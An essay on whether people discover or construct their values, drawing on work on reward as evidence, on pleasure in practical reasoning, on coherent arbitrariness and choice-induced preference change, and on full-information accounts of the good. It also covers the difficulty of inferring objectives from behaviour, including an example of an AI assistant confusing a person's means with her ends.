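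People who say that the good is pleasure have to admit that some pleasures are bad. Others say that it is knowledge, but when asked what it is knowledge of, they can only answer "the good". Socrates declines to give a definition of his own.

Suppose a man has told his friends for years that he wants to run a restaurant. He opens one, dreads going in each day, and sells it after a year. He says he only thought he wanted to run one. He may have discovered something that was true of him all along. Or he may have had no settled want until he acted, and has been making up his mind ever since. Some philosophers would say that he really wants whatever he would want if he knew everything relevant, and that he learned some of this during the year.

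### Disgust, enjoyment and ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, would take the man's remark literally. On their reading, he is saying that he was wrong about his own values, not only that restaurants no longer attract him. They use "values" to mean something in a person's mind that his words, choices and pleasures all indicate imperfectly.

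Having beliefs about one's values is different from merely adapting, as skin does when it thickens where a tool rubs it. If people do have such beliefs, it is puzzling where the evidence for them comes from, since facts about the world don't by themselves settle what anyone should pursue. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the evidence is *reward*, meaning the brain's own signals, such as enjoyment and disgust.

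In one example, a person tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells him that escamoles are ant larvae. He pictures himself eating insects, and his disgust lowers his estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells him that they are very healthy. He feels nothing at this news, but he already values health, so his estimate goes up. Finally, he reflects that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth. That aversion could have caused the disgust whatever his values were, so he partly restores his estimate, even if he still feels some disgust.

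Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that after the first taste he sees an 80 per cent chance that escamoles suit his values. If only his values could cause disgust, he would feel it 90 per cent of the time with a food that conflicted with them and 10 per cent of the time with a food that suited them. Feeling disgust would then lower the chance that escamoles suit him from 80 per cent (odds of 4:1) to about 31 per cent (odds of 4:9).

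Now suppose that the aversion to insects alone would cause disgust 60 per cent of the time. He would then feel disgust 96 per cent of the time if escamoles conflicted with his values, and 64 per cent if they suited them. Since he would probably feel it either way, the odds that they suit his values fall only to 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent.

To do this calculation, he has to know which feelings come from his values and which have some other cause. Wentworth and Lorell take this up in a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a strange object that exists only in a computer-generated video. Viewers can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later, because one object accounts for many images. Similarly, they claim, a person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values gives a compact account of many of his reward signals.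 They accept that the signals might not fit together in this way, in which case a sceptic who said there was nothing to discover would be right. (The condition allows for some stray feelings, so it is easier to meet than the exact test for trades in tea and coffee.)

On this account, a man who wants power may find that he is squeamish about stepping on other people to get it. If he would always have felt this way, he has learned something about his values. Ageing or having children can change a person's reward signals for years, and then it makes sense to say that their values have changed. A drug rush is more like a fault in the signal, as when half a television screen turns blue.

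One reader raised the case of rats that avoid salt but come to like it when their bodies run short. Their values seem to reverse, but all their behaviour also fits a single value, having the right amount of salt. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the second description is better if it summarizes the rewards more compactly.

Another reader pointed out that some people just say a drug is awesome. Whether a person treats the rush as his own want or as interference may depend on how he feels about being someone who takes drugs, which he may have picked up from the people around him. This is a serious difficulty, because the man eating larvae makes the same kind of judgement when he disowns his disgust. He could instead have kept the disgust and disowned his enjoyment of the taste as a crude response to fat.

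### When the evidence is biased

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, a 2026 talk, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx compares reward signals to light reaching the eye. The brain uses the light to estimate how far away a chair is, but the estimate is about the chair, not the light. He argues that the mind similarly uses reward signals to estimate the hidden quantity it is trying to obtain, which he calls *basic value*. Pressing a button that stimulated the signals directly would be like creating an optical illusion for oneself.

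De Font-Reaulx also gives conditions under which this kind of learning works. A simple learner's estimates approach the true values if the signals are right on average, but may not if the signals are systematically misleading. Suppose fruit is worth 5 to a woman and cake is worth 2, but the sugar in cake adds 4 to the pleasure of eating it. Cake will seem to her to be worth 6, and eating more of it will only make her more confident in that wrong estimate.

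She could correct the error if she already knew that she valued health and then learned what cake does to it. But if every signal she has about health is biased too, she can't find out from those signals, just as a climber can't learn about a hidden peak from the slopes she has felt.

### A tree, a waitress and new ends

The philosopher Elijah Millgram also treats pleasure as evidence, but he takes it as evidence of what is worth wanting, rather than of what a person already values. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (Millgram, 1993) describes Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. When she found a tree that had lost almost all its leaves, she tried to save it because a replacement would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. This thrilled her, and she concluded that she liked the challenge of reviving living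 things and wanted her next job to involve it.

Michelle started out wanting to save money and ended up with a different aim. Millgram thinks she learned this new aim by something like induction, which is reasoning from particular observations to a general conclusion. He later developed this view in *Practical Induction* (1997). People often face situations where their existing aims don't help much, so they need to be able to learn from experience what to care about.

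According to Millgram, Michelle wanted to tend trees, and her pleasure was a sign that this was worth doing. A critic could object that she wanted pleasure all along and had found a new way to get it. Millgram replies that this confuses the evidence with the goal. When we look in the refrigerator for milk, we want to find out whether it is there. Seeing it makes us feel convinced, but if conviction were the goal, we might seek out persuasive salesmen instead.

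Unpleasant feelings can be evidence too, but working out what they are evidence of may take a long time. Pat, another of Millgram's examples, worked as a waitress in New York while trying to become a dancer. She began each job with enthusiasm, soon hated it, fought with the boss and got fired. She cried constantly and couldn't pay her rent or run errands. Her misery could have been about dancing, money or New York. She eventually noticed that the things that were good for her were going well, and on the first day of another job she quit before taking an order. She later worked for an architect and danced in the evenings.

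Millgram admits that pleasure can mislead, as in drug addiction, but his account doesn't require Michelle to have valued trees before she saved one. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, she learned that caring for living things suited values she already had, while on Millgram's she learned that it was worth caring about. Her story supports both accounts equally, because under either one she should keep doing what she found rewarding until she has reason to distrust the feeling.

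### An aim read back into past acts

Michelle might instead have looked at what she had done and decided what sort of person would do it. Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, suggests that people get many of their values this way. A person asks, in effect, what a coherent agent who had behaved as he has would be trying to do, then adopts the answer as a goal and pursues it more consistently than before.

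The man with the restaurant may have cooked dinner for friends every Saturday for years, partly because he liked food, partly because he was lonely, and partly because they praised him. He wasn't aiming to run a restaurant, but that aim would have made sense of all those Saturdays, so he adopted it. If this is how it happened, he isn't quite right to say that he never wanted a restaurant. He did come to want one, but he was wrong to think that this was why he had cooked the dinners.

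Benson-Tilsen thinks the process begins with inborn reactions and repeats as each new goal affects the behaviour that a person later interprets. For example, a child avoids pain, injury, illness and being alone. Death resembles an extreme form of all these, so a goal of avoiding death would explain what the child already does. This could be how people come to fear death without evolution building in the concept of death.

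He also cites a finding that people are much more likely to put a big ugly sign in their front yard if they first agreed to a small one with a similar message. They may reason that the cause must matter to them because they have already done something for it. This idea resembles the psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which says that people infer their own attitudes partly from their behavior.

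Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the hypothesis is loose. Infants pay special attention to snakes without clearly fearing them, and many adults say they are afraid of them. Perhaps children interpret their own attention as a sign that snakes are dangerous. But he asks why they don't conclude that snakes are good to eat, and why people who stared at faces as infants don't grow up afraid of faces. He doesn't specify how people choose among the many goals that would make sense of their past. Good deeds also sometimes make people feel free to behave worse afterwards, the opposite of what the sign experiment would suggest.

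### Consistent answers from an arbitrary start

The best evidence that people construct their wants comes from experiments in which chance influences what they seem to want. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) describe their earlier study of business students. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy various products at that price. They then stated the most they would pay for each. For one bottle of Côtes du Rhône, students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered $8.64 on average, and those in the highest fifth offered $27.91.

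But all the students offered more for a better bottle of wine than for this one. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. People's first answer is partly arbitrary, but they keep later answers in a sensible order relative to it. Someone who saw only the prices would think the students had firm tastes in wine.

Ariely and colleagues then tested whether people even know if an experience is good or bad. They told 146 students at Berkeley that Ariely, their professor, would give a 15-minute reading of Walt Whitman's poetry. They asked half the students whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if paid $2. All the students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those who had been asked about paying, 35 per cent wanted to attend, compared with 8 per cent of those who had been asked about being paid.

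In a second experiment, at MIT, students who first considered paying $10 for ten minutes of poetry were willing on average to pay for shorter readings. Students who first considered receiving $10 wanted to be paid. The groups disagreed about who should pay, but both named larger sums for longer readings.

The students might have thought that the question contained a hint about how good the reading would be. To rule this out, Ariely read aloud for about a minute to another class, and the last digit of each student's social security number then openly determined which question to answer. Both questions were on the same page:

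| First question | Students | Would attend for free | Average value of attending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you attend if paid? | 46 | 9% | −$4.46 |
| Would you pay to attend? | 35 | 49% | −$1.13 |

These results are strong evidence that the students didn't know what the reading was worth to them, but weaker evidence that it had no fixed worth. Someone very unsure of a suitcase's weight may also give a different estimate after considering a random number, but the suitcase still has a weight. The students gave their answers before the full reading, and some might have found out that night how much they liked Whitman.

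The earlier research partly tested this. After hearing a sample of an unpleasant sound, students said how much they would need to be paid to listen to it for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Between answers, they listened to the sound whenever their price was low enough. Those with lower social security numbers still asked for much less. But the students could all agree that the sound was unpleasant without knowing how much money they should ask for to hear it.

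Ariely and colleagues deliberately chose an ambiguous experience, a poetry reading, and accept that some experiences are clearly good or bad. They argue that marriage, education and emigration are even more ambiguous, because each mixes so many good and bad experiences. They seem right about the initial decision, but a marriage also provides years of further evidence, and the man with the restaurant didn't need a price to notice that he dreaded going to work.

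### Snacks that gain value when chosen

Preferences can also shift while people are choosing. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people stated how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 snacks (*Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, 2024). Each person then made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, with every snack appearing seven times.

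People chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. For all but four people, their other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did. Zylberberg and colleagues then tried a rule that raises a snack's value by a fixed amount whenever a person chooses it and lowers the rejected snack's value by the same amount. The amount that best fitted the choices was 18 cents on average. If someone priced crisps and pretzels at $1.50 each and chose crisps, crisps would be valued at $1.68 and pretzels at $1.32 from then on. The adjusted values also predicted how quickly people chose, although the researchers hadn't used response times to set them.

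A rule like this could improve predictions even if tastes never changed. If a person likes crisps more than her stated price suggests, she will often choose them, and each choice corrects the price. But the experimenters also showed some pairs twice, and people were more likely to repeat their choice when the two occasions were close together. If their tastes had been fixed and only random slips had varied, the gap shouldn't have mattered.

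Zylberberg and colleagues propose that people work out what a snack is worth while they are deciding, and that their state of mind carries over to later choices. Seeing French fries may make someone realize that he wants something salty, and he may still be thinking about salt a few choices later. Their work is good evidence that momentary wants are partly constructed. It is less clear that anything more general changes, because a person's standard could stay the same while his cravings vary, as with the choice between an apple and chocolate.

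### What a fully informed self would advise

Many changes of mind look like progress because they come from better information. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives the example of a thirsty person who stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns it contains poison. We could therefore define a person's objective as what he would want if he knew everything relevant. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observed that philosophers who base well-being on desires seemed by then to agree that it depends on these informed desires, not actual ones.

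Peter Railton, who described the sophisticated hedonist, gave a careful version of this idea. *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of his essays, quotes the central passage. We imagine giving an actual person, A, full information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and call the result A+. We then ask what A+ would want A to want.

The question is what A+ would want for A, which may differ from what A+ would want for himself. A+ already knows how every detective story ends, so he may not want to read one. But he also knows how much A would enjoy not knowing, and may want A to read several. In the same way, A+ could have told the man that a year of running a restaurant would make him miserable.

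This account allows for an objective that nobody has ever known or felt, and that a person can be wrong about all his life. The thirsty man who reached for the glass wanted water the whole time and was only wrong about what was in it, so his mistake was about a means. We need a case more like Michelle's, in which somebody comes to care about something new, to show that information can also correct an end.

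### Lives that no single judge could compare

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Whichever life a person chooses, she will become someone who values some of what it contains. Rosati calls the fully informed self the "Ideal Advisor" and makes two objections, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review.

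A person may have no reason to care what her Advisor, an imaginary version of herself who fully understands her situation, wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to feel how much this hurts them. Her Advisor needs that empathy to understand the situation fully, and so may want her to be kinder. But she doesn't share the empathy behind this wish. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would like her to order chocolate pie.

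Rosati's other objection is that no such Advisor could exist. We can compare two flavours of ice cream because tasting one doesn't change our tastes. But a person has to be sympathetic to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, and insensitive to appreciate a life of cheerful insensitivity. An Advisor who could fully appreciate both would have to change so completely from one to the other that he would have no personality left on which to base a preference.

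Suppose a woman's religious self would score a religious life at 9 and a secular one at 3, while her secular self would score them at 2 and 8. If both selves count equally, the two lives tie at 5.5. The religious life wins by 6.2 to 5 if the religious self gets 60 per cent of the weight, and the secular life wins by 6 to 4.8 if the secular self does. The Advisor could know everything about how both lives feel and still not know which weights to use.

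Norlin thinks Rosati has shown the Advisor to be hard to imagine but not impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to full information. Rosati might accept an account based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. In the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among the motives that the account starts from. The woman who hurts her friends might already want to be kinder, and then she would have a reason to listen.

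These replies make the account more plausible but less able to settle every choice. A limited advisor can still be very useful. Even without a judge who could compare every possible life, the man could have learned a lot about whether he wanted a restaurant by spending a month in someone else's and talking to owners who had sold theirs.

### One choice, several possible aims

We can't tell which objective a person has from her choices, even if we observe all of them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that any behaviour is optimal under an objective that gives every outcome the same value. Objectives that do rank outcomes can also be impossible to tell apart, because the best choice stays the same if we double every reward or add bonuses that cancel out over a whole course of action.

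In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann added that an observer has to know how well the agent chooses. Suppose a man orders tea instead of coffee every day. He may prefer tea and choose well, prefer coffee and always choose the drink he likes less, or have no preference and follow a fixed rule. All three explanations predict his orders perfectly, though the last two seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because silly ones can be just as simple. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people make mistakes.

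Even when we know that someone chooses sensibly, we may not know whether she wants a thing for itself or as a means to something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, in which case the assistant should cook more of them. Or she may dislike the taste and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. Someone could test which explanation is right by offering Alice ice cream that she believes is as healthy as the vegetables.

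When people choose between courses of action, they consider where each one leads as well as the reward it contains. Programs that infer rewards from choices often assume that people consider only the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the choices are between single steps and reflect the value of where each step leads, a common method will learn that value and treat it as the reward, given enough suitable data. Even a small error of this kind can do a great deal of harm.

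Suppose a man dislikes rehearsing but loves giving concerts. A rehearsal is worth −1 to him, a concert is worth 20, and any other evening is worth 0. He can give one concert every 30 days and has to rehearse once for it, so he gets 19 a month. Someone who sees him go willingly to rehearsals might conclude that each is worth 1. They would then value a month with a concert at 21 and a month of rehearsing every evening at 30, although the second would actually be worth −30 to him.

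People can make the same mistake about themselves. Ned worked overtime for his family and could easily have concluded that he wanted money. Benson-Tilsen suggests that some people who pursue money or power for its own sake may have acquired the aim this way, by adopting as an end something they once wanted as a means. If people have values to discover, Ned would be wrong about his values. But if people create their aims by interpreting what they do, he would really have come to want money, and a critic would need another reason to say he had gone wrong.

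A person's choices also depend on which options she thinks of. Aronowitz's *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish home and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, but she still starts planning lunch by asking which of the two to have. If she started by asking whether she wanted something spicy, she might eat a different lunch. Aronowitz argues that Masha still values aspects of her former life, because those values survive in how she divides up her options. This way of dividing them might instead be a leftover habit. It would help to know whether she would miss it if she stopped.

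### Telling discovery from construction

Researchers could extend the poetry experiment by having both groups attend the whole reading and then offering them another for free. If the gap between 49 and 9 per cent disappeared, the students probably already had a taste for or against such readings, which the first question had obscured. If the gap remained after several readings, the question would seem to have helped create the taste. Researchers could test larger aims the same way by following people for years after chance had led them to different first steps, such as joining a choir or a football club.

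A record of what people felt before they changed their minds would also help. The man might have kept a diary while he was still telling his friends about the restaurant. If it showed that he loved cooking on Saturdays but hated planning for large parties and dealing with suppliers, that would favour discovery, because the evidence existed before he interpreted it. If he wrote cheerfully until the week he decided to sell, and then began to remember years of doubts, he would seem to have constructed at least part of the story.

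Benson-Tilsen suggests a test: people who have really adopted a goal should still pursue it when nobody is watching, while those who only want to impress others should be less likely to. This test doesn't distinguish an adopted goal from a discovered one, since a person would pursue either in private. He acknowledges that the two can be hard to tell apart. Someone who notices that he keeps thinking about a subject may decide that it matters to him, and he could be choosing a new interest or recognizing one he already had.

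No experiment could prove that a person's objective is what a fully informed self would want him to want, because that is partly a claim about which wants should count. But the account would be more useful if people who learned about the same lives in different orders came to agree. We could ask people who had left a religion for a secular life, and others who had done the reverse, which life was better. Agreement between the groups would be some evidence of a shared standpoint for comparing the two lives. If each group preferred the life it had moved to, Rosati's objection would look stronger, though people who change their way of life by choice are likely to prefer the new one anyway.
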